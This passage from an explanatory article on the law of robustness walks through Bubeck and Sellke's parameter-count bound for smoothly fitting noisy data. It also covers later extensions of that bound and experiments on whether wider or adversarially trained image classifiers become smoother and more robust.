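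$$\left(e^{-d/L^2}\right)^{n} = e^{-nd/L^2}$$

again ignoring constants in the exponent.

But a developer chooses the function after seeing the data. Bubeck and Sellke account for this with a union bound, which uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the developer can choose among N functions, all with Lipschitz constant at most L, the probability that any of them fits is at most N × e^(−nd/L²).

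A model with p adjustable parameters has infinitely many settings, but most are nearly identical. Rounding each parameter to a fine grid changes the outputs very little and leaves roughly e^p distinct functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The chance that some smooth setting fits the data is therefore at most about

$$e^{\,p \,-\, nd/L^2}$$

which is close to zero unless p is at least nd/L², or equivalently L is at least √(nd/p).

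For example, suppose there are 1,000 data points in 100 dimensions, so nd is 100,000, and we ignore constants and logarithms. A model with 1,000 parameters has about e^1,000 settings. If L is 5, each setting fits the labels with probability e^(−4,000), so the chance that any setting fits them is at most e^(−3,000). The two exponents cancel only when L reaches 10.

| Parameters | Minimum Lipschitz constant | Largest radius that constant can guarantee |
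|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. The margin is 1 because the model outputs exactly +1 or −1 at the training points, which also fixes the scale of its outputs. A classifier's score has no fixed scale, so *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves a law for classifiers that uses the average distance to the decision boundary instead of the Lipschitz constant.

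The full proof covers noisy labels in general and models that fit them only partly. Write g(x) for the average label at input x, and z_i = y_i − g(x_i) for the noise in the i-th label. The training error then splits into three parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2 \;-\; \frac2n\sum_i z_i\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big) \;+\; \frac1n\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2$$

With enough data, the first part is close to σ², and the last is never negative. The total can be as low as σ² − ε only if the average of z_i(f(x_i) − g(x_i)) is at least about ε/2. g contributes almost nothing to that average, because it is fixed by the distribution and the noise averages to zero at every input. The model's outputs must therefore correlate with the noise.

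The outputs of a fixed smooth function rarely do so, because they hardly vary. Bubeck and Sellke bound the probability by

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2\,nd}{9^4\,c\,L^2}\right)$$

apart from small terms that don't depend on the function. The union bound then works as before, and the ε² in the exponent becomes the factor ε in the theorem.

### How much the hidden constants matter

The example above left out the constants, and these are large. Peter states the law with all of them:

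$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cQ}}, \qquad Q = p\,\log\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{16}{\delta}$$

Here W is the diameter of the region containing the parameters, J is the most the output can change per unit change in the parameters, and δ is the probability that the statement fails.

Suppose a model exactly fits coin-flip labels, so that ε = 1, on 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Let c = 1, WJ = 1 million and δ = 1%. For a model with 100,000 parameters, the simplified formula √(nd/p) gives a lower bound of about 22 on the Lipschitz constant. The full formula, which includes the constants, gives a lower bound of only 0.01. This adds no restriction, because any function on a sphere of radius 1 that equals +1 at one point and −1 at another has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. The full formula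 gives a bound of 1 or more only for models with fewer than ten parameters.

Peter does not claim that these constants are the best possible, and a sharper proof might improve them a great deal. As it stands, the theorem establishes how the minimum Lipschitz constant scales with n, d and p, but not a threshold that one can apply to a particular model. Any comparison of nd with an actual parameter count assumes that the true constants are close to 1.

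### Why the bound is nearly tight

No proof could improve the scaling itself by much, because models exist that come close to the bound. For random points on a sphere, Bubeck and Sellke construct one by placing a bump at every training point:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\; g\big(\|x-x_i\|\big)$$

The function g equals 1 at distance zero and falls smoothly to zero as the distance grows. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, unless there are enormously many of them. If g falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/2, the bumps around these points do not overlap, so the combined function equals y_i at each x_i and has a Lipschitz constant of 2.

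Specifying this function requires d coordinates and a label for each of the n points, or n(d + 1) numbers in total. For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, that is 101,000 parameters, 1% more than the 100,000 in the table.

Fitting noisy data smoothly requires extra parameters because a small class of functions contains too few smooth ones for any of them to match the noise. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022) instead attributes the need for extra parameters to the large distances between random points, but those distances make a smooth fit easier because they leave room for wide, gentle bumps.

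The same construction works with fewer parameters if one first projects all the inputs onto a fixed subspace with p/n dimensions and places the bumps there. With 10,000 parameters for 1,000 points, the subspace has 10 dimensions. Projecting from 100 dimensions to 10 shrinks typical distances by a factor of √10, so the bumps have to be narrower by the same factor and about 3.2 times as steep, which is the increase in the table. Some points land unusually close together and need even narrower bumps, so the match holds only up to logarithmic factors.

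The bump model is smooth and fits the training data, which is all the theorem requires, but it is useless as a classifier. It has memorised every label, including the wrong ones, and outputs zero for nearly every new input. Having nd parameters makes a smooth fit possible for some class of functions, but a neural network of that size may not be capable of one, and training may not find it even if it exists.

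### MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published experiments in a discussion they call "highly speculative". For MNIST, they used networks of several sizes that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. Accuracy on attacked digits rose sharply from about 10%, no better than guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

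MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd would be 47 million if every pixel varied independently. But pixels in the corners are nearly always black, and those along a pen stroke change together, so the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary, is much smaller. Bubeck and Sellke assumed a value between 15 and 150, which puts nd between about 1 million and 10 million. That is somewhat above the observed range, but closer to it than the 60,000 given by the traditional rule of one parameter per data point.

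For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 200,000 numbers in each image. The law then requires 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. In 2021, networks trained to be robust on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke raised the "tantalizing possibility" that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist simply because networks were still too small.

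This conclusion depends almost entirely on the choice of effective dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. In a space with m dimensions, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours within it by about 2^m, so m can be estimated from the spacing of the neighbours. The estimates were 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours were used. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) instead used a method based on image-generating models and estimated about 97 dimensions for MNIST.

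| Data | Dimension | Basis | n × d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7–13 | Pope and colleagues | 0.4–0.8 million |
| MNIST | 15–150 | Bubeck and Sellke | 1–10 million |
| MNIST | 97 | Image-generating models | 6 million |
| MNIST | 784 | Number of pixels | 47 million |
| ImageNet | 26–43 | Pope and colleagues | 0.4–0.6 billion |
| ImageNet | About 700–7,000 | Bubeck and Sellke | 10–100 billion |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | Numbers per image | 2,100 billion |

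With Pope and colleagues' figures, nd for MNIST falls inside the observed range of 0.2 to 3 million, a better match than with Bubeck and Sellke's own figures. For ImageNet, the same method gives about half a billion. Networks had already reached that size by 2021, so a shortage of parameters would no longer explain why they weren't robust. An estimate that can change by a factor of 100 or more is hard to test against data.

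It is also unclear whether a nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension suits the theorem. The estimate measures how many ways an image can vary locally, whereas the theorem depends on how little a smooth function varies across the whole distribution. If the data are stretched far in one direction, their local dimension can be high, yet a smooth function that follows that direction takes very different values at the two ends. The dimension relevant to the law would then be lower than the local one.

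Bubeck and Sellke list further difficulties. People rarely disagree about MNIST digits, so the labels contain little literal noise. Bubeck and Sellke propose treating the hard part of the task as noise instead, and setting the noise level at the error rate of reasonably good ordinary models, which is a couple of percent. Another difficulty is that Mądry and colleagues limited the change to each pixel, whereas the theorem measures straight-line distance between whole images.

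The experiments measured accuracy under attack on new images, whereas the theorem concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke assume that a model which resists attacks on new images must have a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant, but they call the relation between these three properties an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (2026) is one attempt to connect the law to robustness on new inputs.

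Given these uncertainties, the MNIST comparison is weak evidence that the law is relevant to real networks. With a plausible choice of d and the constants set to 1, nd can come within about a factor of ten of the network size at which robustness appeared.

### A limit on small models

The theorem gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that restricts only small models. If p is far below nd, a model that fits the data below the noise level cannot be smooth. If p is above nd, the theorem does not restrict the model, which may be smooth or extremely steep. A large network can usually reproduce any function that a smaller one computes, for instance by setting the extra weights to zero, so it can be just as steep. Experiments are needed to show whether training leads large networks to smoother functions.

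The bound also barely constrains where a small model is steep. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the labels and still have an exponentially small average squared slope. Such a function could be steep in tiny regions around the memorised points and almost flat everywhere else. New inputs would almost never fall in the steep regions, and an attacker who can make only small changes to those inputs might not reach them either. The theorem therefore does not prove that a small model would have a high attack success rate, which is normally measured on new inputs.

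The trade-off also depends on how one measures smoothness. Another measure, for two-layer networks, is the Barron norm, which roughly adds up the sizes of the neurons' weights. According to Bubeck and Sellke, a network can minimize its Barron norm and its number of neurons at the same time. They leave open which other measures of smoothness require extra parameters.

A developer can also avoid the bound by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping, which ends training once the error reaches the noise level. With 10% of labels flipped, that would be a training error of 0.36. If the underlying pattern is simple and smooth, a small model can learn it and stay smooth without fitting the flipped labels. Bubeck and Sellke cite 2020 experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter that found early stopping helps in adversarial training.

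Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, could have the same effect. Suppose the large model has enough parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly, and has done so. The developer then trains the small model on the large model's answers to fresh inputs. The small model never has to fit the original noise, so the theorem does not imply that it must be steep. But if it also reproduced the large model's answers at the original training points, including the wrong labels, it would again be fitting the data below the noise level, and the bound for its smaller parameter count would apply.

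## How far does the parameter requirement hold beyond the original theorem?

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem assumes isoperimetric inputs, noisy labels and weights of limited size. It measures error by squared differences and robustness by the Lipschitz constant. Later papers relax most of these conditions. In most versions, a robust fit still takes more parameters than an ordinary one, but the number required depends on the assumptions. For some kinds of input, it falls from n × d to little more than n. For robustness on new inputs, the worst-case requirement grows exponentially with the dimension.

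### Inputs without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allowed any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1. They proved that a model which fits n noisy labels ε below the noise level has

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}$$

Without isoperimetry, the bound no longer depends on the dimension d. For an arbitrary distribution, the proof only shows that a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits all the labels with probability at most about e^(−n/L²), instead of e^(−nd/L²). The union bound then gives p ≥ n/L². In the previous section's example of 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, a model with 1,000 parameters needed a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. Under the weaker bound, the minimum is only 1.

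Wu and colleagues conclude that on the order of n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. A lower bound cannot prove this, and isoperimetric inputs still require nd parameters. But inputs that vary in few directions need fewer. If they all lie on a sphere in a fixed m-dimensional subspace, and m is large enough to keep random points apart, the bump model from the previous section needs only m + 1 numbers per point.

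As empirical support, Wu and colleagues point out that models with about 1 million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. That is about 20 parameters per image, although each image has 3,072 numbers. The original law could explain this equally well if the effective dimension of the images is about 20 or less.

Wu and colleagues also proved a limit that no number of parameters can overcome:

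$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \varepsilon\, n^{1/d}$$

Among n points in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, neighbours are at most about n^(−1/d) apart. Noisy labels often differ between neighbours, and a function that fits both labels has to change by a fixed amount over that distance. For 60,000 points, the distance is about 0.33 in 10 dimensions but 0.9 in 100, so crowding matters mainly for low-dimensional data.

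Peter studied an intermediate case, log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and tails that can be heavier than a Gaussian's but no heavier than exponential. He proved the original rate √(nd/p) for distributions with exponential tails, provided that Q, the complexity term in the full formula above, is at most 61n. With the values used above for the other constants, this condition allows only about 3.4 parameters per data point. For log-concave inputs in general, the bound is also weaker by a factor of √(log d), but a 2026 proof of a conjecture in convex geometry removes this factor.

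For larger models, the bound falls to about n√d/p, so the guaranteed requirement for a smooth fit is n√d parameters instead of nd. With 1,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, that is 100,000 parameters instead of 10 million. Peter constructed an example with log-concave inputs in which the weaker bound is correct up to a constant, so the original rate cannot be proved for all log-concave inputs. But his construction works only when Q is more than 268 million times n, far beyond any practical ratio.

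### Weights of any size

The original proof rounds every weight to a grid and counts the resulting functions. This fails when weights can be arbitrarily large, because the grid is then infinite. Shmalo solved the problem for two-layer networks by counting functions directly. For k neurons of a piecewise-linear kind, such as the ReLU, which outputs max(0, t), he proved that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{k\,\log(knd/\varepsilon)}}$$

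Each ReLU neuron adds a kink to the function, an abrupt change of slope along a flat surface (a hyperplane). Kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel, because most points on one hyperplane do not lie on any other. If the whole function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope cannot change by more than 2L at a kink. A function with a small L therefore has only mild kinks, even if the network produces them with very large weights that largely offset each other. Shmalo merged such redundant neurons to obtain weights of limited size, and the counting argument then worked again.

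This argument does not extend to deeper networks, since three-layer networks with huge weights can violate the law. It also fails for smooth activation functions, which have no kinks. The conjecture remains open for these functions at most widths when the dimension is high.

Shmalo's proof also shows that the raw number of parameters can be the wrong measure. In a second version of the theorem, the number of distinct kinks replaces the number of neurons, as long as it does not exceed n. A network with a million neurons but only 1,000 distinct kinks is therefore subject to the same bound as one with 1,000 neurons. Pruning, in which a developer removes most of a network's weights, can instead make the relevant count larger than the number of remaining parameters. Peter reports that Kumar, Luo and Sellke extended the law to pruned networks in 2024 by adding to the parameter count the information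 about the data contained in the choice of which weights to keep.

Another approach limits the total size of the weights instead of their number. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* derives a lower bound of this type that shrinks exponentially as the number of layers grows. This suggests that depth makes smooth fitting much easier, but a weaker lower bound does not prove that deep networks fit more smoothly.

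### The loss used to train classifiers

Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extended the law to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Given a convex function φ, the divergence between a label y and a prediction ŷ is

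$$D_\phi(y,\hat y) = \phi(y)-\phi(\hat y)-\langle\nabla\phi(\hat y),\, y-\hat y\rangle$$

Setting φ(x) = ‖x‖² gives squared error, and setting φ(x) to the sum of x_i log x_i gives cross-entropy.

For all these losses, the best possible prediction is the average label for the input. The proof depends on this property, which gives each loss a well-defined noise level. For cross-entropy, the noise level is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. With two classes and 10% of labels flipped at random, it is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1, or about 0.325. A model with an average training loss of 0.1 is 0.225 below the noise level.

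For K classes, Das and colleagues proved that the scores from which the model computes its probabilities satisfy

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The guaranteed parameter requirement is therefore about nd/K². Dividing by K² hardly matters with two classes, but with 1,000 it makes the requirement a million times smaller than nd. The theorem also assumes that the number of data points grows with K³, so 1,000 classes require at least about a billion. The proof splits ε evenly among the classes, so a sharper argument might improve the dependence on K.

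Another condition is that every label must have some minimum probability for every input. This excludes, for example, a photograph of a car that nobody would ever label "zebra". But the minimum can be very small, because it affects only the number of data points required, and only logarithmically.

### The distance to the decision boundary

A classifier's Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness because the classifier's score has no fixed scale. Dividing a spam filter's score g(x) by 1,000 also divides its Lipschitz constant by 1,000, but the filter gives the same answers and is exactly as easy to attack.

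von Berg and colleagues therefore measure robustness in the space of inputs. Their class stability is the average distance from an input to the nearest one that the classifier f labels differently:

$$S(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\inf\{\|x-z\| : f(z)\neq f(x)\}\,\right]$$

If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the decision boundary is at 0, the class stability is 0.5, whatever the scale of the score. If the answer instead alternates every 0.1, the class stability is below 0.03.

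Their law applies to a finite set F of classifiers, with isoperimetric inputs and log|F| at least n. Let R* be the lowest error rate on new data that any classifier in F achieves. With high probability, every classifier f in F whose training error rate is at most R* − ε satisfies

$$S(f) < \max\left\{\frac{3A}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log|F|}{nd}},\;\; \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6A}{\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

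where A is a fixed number and c is the constant from the definition of isoperimetry. Here log|F| plays the role of the parameter count. If it is close to n, the class stability is at most about 1/√d, ignoring constants. In 10,000 dimensions, an attacker then has to move the average input by only about 1% of its length. To allow a distance comparable to the length of the input, log|F| has to be about nd.

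The finite-class condition is not very restrictive, because networks with p weights of 32 bits each form a finite class, with log|F| at most about 22p. The condition is needed because rounding the weights can drastically change a classifier's answers. If the score is w × tanh(x), for example, changing w from 0.0005 to −0.0005 reverses almost every answer.

For infinite classes, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar law for the average of |g(x)| divided by the Lipschitz constant of g. This is the average radius that the margin guarantees, and it never exceeds the class stability. The conclusion is weaker than in the finite case because the true distance to the boundary could be much larger even when the guaranteed radius is small.

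The finite-class law also depends on technical conditions, chiefly that the input space is connected. Without them, the proof gives a requirement of only about n√d instead of nd. Noise has a broader meaning here than in the original theorem, because R* includes errors due to the limits of the model family. If no classifier in F can represent the correct pattern, R* is positive even when every label is correct.

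The original theorem leaves open the possibility that a small model is steep only in places where new inputs rarely fall. This law closes that gap because class stability is the average distance from new inputs to the boundary. If that average is 0.01, at most a tenth of new inputs can be more than 0.1 from the boundary, so an attacker who can move an input by slightly more than 0.1 can change the answer for at least nine inputs in ten. So under the law's assumptions, a small model that has memorised noise is vulnerable on new data too.

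However, even an enormous model is vulnerable on some data. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the classifier divides them into two equal halves. The isoperimetric property of the sphere implies that more than 99% of the inputs are within 0.1 of the boundary between the halves, however many parameters the model has. The law is therefore more useful for data in separate clusters, where most of a cluster can share a label. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures of such clusters.

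### Fitting a ball around every training point

Robust memorization means fitting every training point along with a ball of fixed radius around it. Theorems about it assume neither noisy labels nor isoperimetry. They give a number of parameters that is enough for some network to robustly fit any training set of n points, so a particular data set may need fewer.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that a class of functions that can robustly fit any n sufficiently separated points must have a VC dimension of at least about nd, where d is the input dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For ordinary memorization, a VC dimension of about n log n can be enough.

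Gao and colleagues' result implies only that robust memorization takes at least about √(nd) parameters, not nd, because the VC dimension of a network with p parameters can be as high as about p². For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, that is 1,000 parameters, fewer than the number of points.

Ordinary memorization can take as few as about √n parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, because the theory allows weights of unlimited precision. But n coin-flip labels contain n bits, so each of those parameters has to store about √n bits. For 60,000 labels, that means about 245 parameters with 245 bits each. With 32-bit weights, at least 1,875 parameters are necessary. The law of robustness rules out this kind of storage, so its parameter counts are not directly comparable with those for ordinary memorization.

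*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) calculates how the requirement grows with the protected radius. The radius is given as a fraction ρ of half the distance between the two closest points with different labels. At ρ = 1, the balls around those two points touch, and no continuous function can fit both completely. The table shows how many parameters are sufficient, up to constants and logarithms, with an example for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions.

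| Protected radius ρ | Sufficient parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | 100 at ρ = 0.000001 |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | n d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) | 1,000 at ρ = 0.001 |
| From there to 1 | n d² ρ⁴ | 6.25 million at ρ = 0.5 |

In the middle range, the network may fail on an arbitrarily small part of each ball. Robustness to very small perturbations therefore requires no extra parameters, but the number required then rises steeply as the perturbations grow.

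For larger radii, the exact requirement is unknown. Kim and colleagues proved that at least about

$$\left(\rho^2\min\{n,d\}+1\right)d \;+\; \min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\,\sqrt d\right\}\sqrt n$$

parameters are necessary. In the example with ρ = 0.5, this is about 2,700, less than a two-thousandth of the number known to be sufficient. Much of the lower bound comes from the width of the first layer. Some training sets need at least ρ² × d neurons there, or 25 in the example, and each of these has a weight for every input coordinate.

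The parameter requirement also depends on how parameters are counted. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, count only non-zero weights, whereas Kim and colleagues count every entry in the weight matrices. Li and colleagues constructed a network that robustly fits any training set when ρ is below one half, using about nd non-zero weights, or about 1 million in the example.

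Real data may often fall in the range that needs fewer parameters. Li and colleagues cite 2020 measurements by Yang and colleagues, who found that the distance between classes in real data sets tends to be much larger than the radius of a typical attack. But the range that needs fewer parameters shrinks as the dimension grows. For images with 3,072 numbers, the middle row of the table ends at a ratio of about 0.004.

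### Resisting attacks on new inputs

Adversarially trained image classifiers can resist nearly all attacks on their training images and still fail on many new images when those are attacked. Li and colleagues propose that this happens because the networks are too small. They proved that robust generalization can require a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension, even when the two classes are well separated and a linear boundary divides them perfectly.

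The proof starts with a grid of points on a plane. With 10 positions along each of the plane's d − 1 directions, the grid has 10^(d−1) points. Each point is moved slightly to one side of the plane or the other, chosen arbitrarily, and its side determines its label. A simple linear classifier labels every point correctly, but an attacker can push any point back onto the plane, where its side no longer reveals its label. A robust classifier therefore has to encode the correct label for each grid position.

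Since the list of choices is arbitrary, a network that can handle every list must be able to label the grid in every possible way. Its VC dimension is therefore at least 10^(d−1), so its parameter count must also grow exponentially with d. Li and colleagues extend the argument to networks that make a limited share of errors. For this grid, their lower bound is about 10^((d−1)/6) parameters, or roughly 1,500 for d = 20 and 3 × 10^16 for d = 100.

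This is an unusual worst case. The correct answer on the plane follows no pattern, so a model could learn it only by seeing a large share of the grid, which would take exponentially many examples. Extra parameters alone would not help. The result proves that well-separated, linearly separable classes are not enough to guarantee robust generalization at a practical size. It does not show that real images or emails have this structure. Li and colleagues offer their explanation of real networks' failures as a conjecture.

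Low-dimensional data require fewer parameters. Li and colleagues show that if the inputs lie on a suitably regular k-dimensional surface, a number of parameters roughly exponential in k is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary. For example, if each extra dimension doubled the requirement, 10 dimensions would multiply it by about 1,000 and 40 dimensions by about a trillion.

According to *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025), if robustly memorizing a training set is much harder than memorizing it in the ordinary way, a network's robust accuracy on new data has an upper limit, which may be low.

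Label noise creates a further gap between error on training data and error on new data, and adding parameters cannot close it. *Does Order Matter* proves that, for a model with Lipschitz constant L and training error e, an attack of radius r raises the training error to at most (√e + Lr)². On new data, the expected error is at least the noise level σ², even without an attack, because no model can predict the noise in new labels. In the earlier example, the noise level is 0.36 and the training error is 0.06. If L is 1 and r is 0.1, the error on attacked training inputs is at most 0.12, but the expected error on attacked new inputs is at least 0.36. A larger model may fit the training noise more smoothly, but this does not lower the minimum error on new data.

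The last table compares the parameter requirements for a fixed level of robustness, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Result | Main assumptions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Isoperimetric inputs, noisy labels, limited weights | At least nd |
| Wu and colleagues | Any bounded inputs, noisy labels, limited weights | At least n |
| Peter | Inputs with exponential tails, noisy labels, limited weights | At least n√d |
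| Shmalo | Two layers, piecewise-linear neurons, weights of any size | At least n neurons, or about nd parameters |
| Das and colleagues | Cross-entropy with K classes, every label possible for every input | At least nd/K² |
| von Berg and colleagues | Finite class of classifiers, isoperimetric inputs | At least nd |
| Gao and colleagues | Robust memorization of any separated training set, large radius | At least √(nd) |
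| Kim and colleagues | Robust memorization of any training set, radius ρ | √n sufficient for tiny ρ, nd²ρ⁴ for large ρ |
| Li and colleagues | Robust memorization with ρ below one half | nd non-zero weights sufficient |
| Li and colleagues | Robust generalization, worst-case data | Exponential in d, or in k on a k-dimensional surface |

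## Do bigger networks become smoother and more robust when trained?

According to the law of robustness, a network with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly. The law does not imply that training makes a larger network smooth, so researchers have measured whether it does. Most have used images, because pixel values are close to the continuous inputs that the theorems assume. They generally find that networks become smoother as they grow past the size needed to fit the training data. Adversarial training also works better in larger networks, but only modestly. On small photographs, a network with ten times as many parameters is about three percentage points more accurate under attack.

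### Estimating the slope of a real network

The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, so Khromov and Singh (2023) calculated a lower and an upper bound for it in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. The lower bound is the steepest slope of the network at any training image, and the upper bound is the product of the Lipschitz constants of the separate layers. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

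The lower estimate seems much closer to the truth. In a toy problem with only two inputs, Khromov and Singh checked a million points across the whole input space. The steepest slope they found was 144, while the lower estimate was 136 and the upper was 389. For a smaller network, ResNet18, they blended the images where it was steepest, and the slopes at these blends were less than twice as large as at the original images. Sampling can still miss narrow steep regions, and the law of robustness could hold even if a small network were steep only in those regions.

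### Smoothness and width

Khromov and Singh tested how smoothness depends on size by training convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Both estimates rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit the training images, and then fell. Error on new images followed the same curve, a pattern known as double descent. Other architectures and data sets gave similar results.

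Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same shape with a different measure, the root-mean-square slope over the training images. They replaced up to 20% of the labels with random ones, and left out weight decay and other techniques that might make a network smoother. The slope peaked at about the smallest width at which the network classified every training image correctly. They found the same shape in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and report similar results for machine translation.

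These curves are compatible with the law of robustness. Networks below the peak cannot fit all the labels, so the law may not restrict them. Beyond the peak, the law's minimum Lipschitz constant falls as the number of parameters grows. But the law only sets a minimum, so it cannot explain why large networks become smoother when trained.

The experiment that most closely matches the theorem's assumptions uses random labels. Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and found that very wide networks fitted even random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did. At a given width, shuffling more labels made the network steeper until there were too many to memorise, after which it became smoother again. This makes sense because a network that cannot memorise random labels does best by giving the same answer for every input, which requires no slope. Steepness also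 rose and then fell with width when no labels were shuffled, so this pattern does not depend on added noise.

Gamba and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why training finds smoother functions in wider networks. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, so any small change to x has the same effect on the rest of the network as some change to W. For each image, this gives

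$$\|\nabla_x f\| \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\;\|\nabla_W f\|$$

The left-hand side is the slope with respect to the input, and the last factor is the slope with respect to the first layer's weights. If W has size 2 and the image has length 20, the input slope is at most a tenth of the weight slope. So if changing a network's weights barely changes its output, changing its input can't change the output much either.

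Gamba and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss around the trained weights and found that it also peaked near the point where the network could just fit the data. Wider networks therefore ended up in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights matter less. This finding links two kinds of smoothness but does not explain why wider networks reach flatter regions.

Training does not make networks smoother than they were at the start. In another experiment by Khromov and Singh, the lower estimate grew 63-fold during training in a network with layers 256 neurons wide and 40-fold in one with layers 65,536 wide.

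### Distance to the decision boundary

von Berg and colleagues tested how class stability, the average distance to the decision boundary, changes with width. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Each network had to reach at least 99% accuracy on its training images. They then ran several attacks on test images and recorded the smallest change that worked.

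The average distance generally increased with width and then levelled off. It also increased in networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, so the trend does not depend on the network having a smooth score.

The exception was the eight-layer network on MNIST, where the distance at first fell as width increased. Von Berg and colleagues attribute this to training time. The narrowest networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed only two. Further training keeps increasing the margins even when the answers are already correct. When they trained every network for seven passes, the distance rose with width throughout.

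Equal training time favours the wide networks, though, because they fit the data sooner and their margins keep growing during the remaining passes. The results for networks up to 16,384 neurons wide are more convincing, because all of these networks needed a similar number of passes to reach 99% and the distance still rose with width.

A large distance is not always good, because it can also make a wrong answer harder to change. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the new CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the average distance also includes the images they got wrong.

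The trend can also reverse. In a simple artificial task with Gaussian inputs of small variance, the distance rose with width and then levelled off. When the variance was large, the distance became irregular and fell in the widest networks. Increasing the variance weakens the isoperimetry condition, so this result does not contradict the law, but extra width does not make networks more robust on every kind of data.

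### Adversarial training at different sizes

The networks in the previous experiments had only ordinary training. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, adversarial training worked only above a certain network size. In 2017, their CIFAR-10 network classified 44% of images correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by about 3% of its range. By 2023 the record was 71%, and the best models were often very large.

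Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much of this progress more computation could buy. They adversarially trained 320 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters, varying the loss function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of synthetic images. Taking the best network at each level of computation, they found that accuracy under attack grew as

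$$\text{accuracy} \propto \text{computation}^{\,0.01}$$

Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, which would raise it from 60% to 61.4%.

Details of the training procedure can matter more than that. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published network with 63.6% accuracy but reached only 59.9%, despite carefully checking their code and settings. According to their fitted curve, closing that gap with computation alone would take almost 400 times as much.

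This fit does not isolate parameter count, because the networks used extra computation in several ways. Debenedetti and colleagues found that model size mattered more when they added a million synthetic images to the training set. Without those images, the loss function and the averaging of weights during training made a large difference. Howe and colleagues cite other studies in which greater depth, greater width and more unlabelled data each made image models more robust.

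Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effect of size from that of data. They adversarially trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. For synthetic images of perfect quality, their fitted formula for the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

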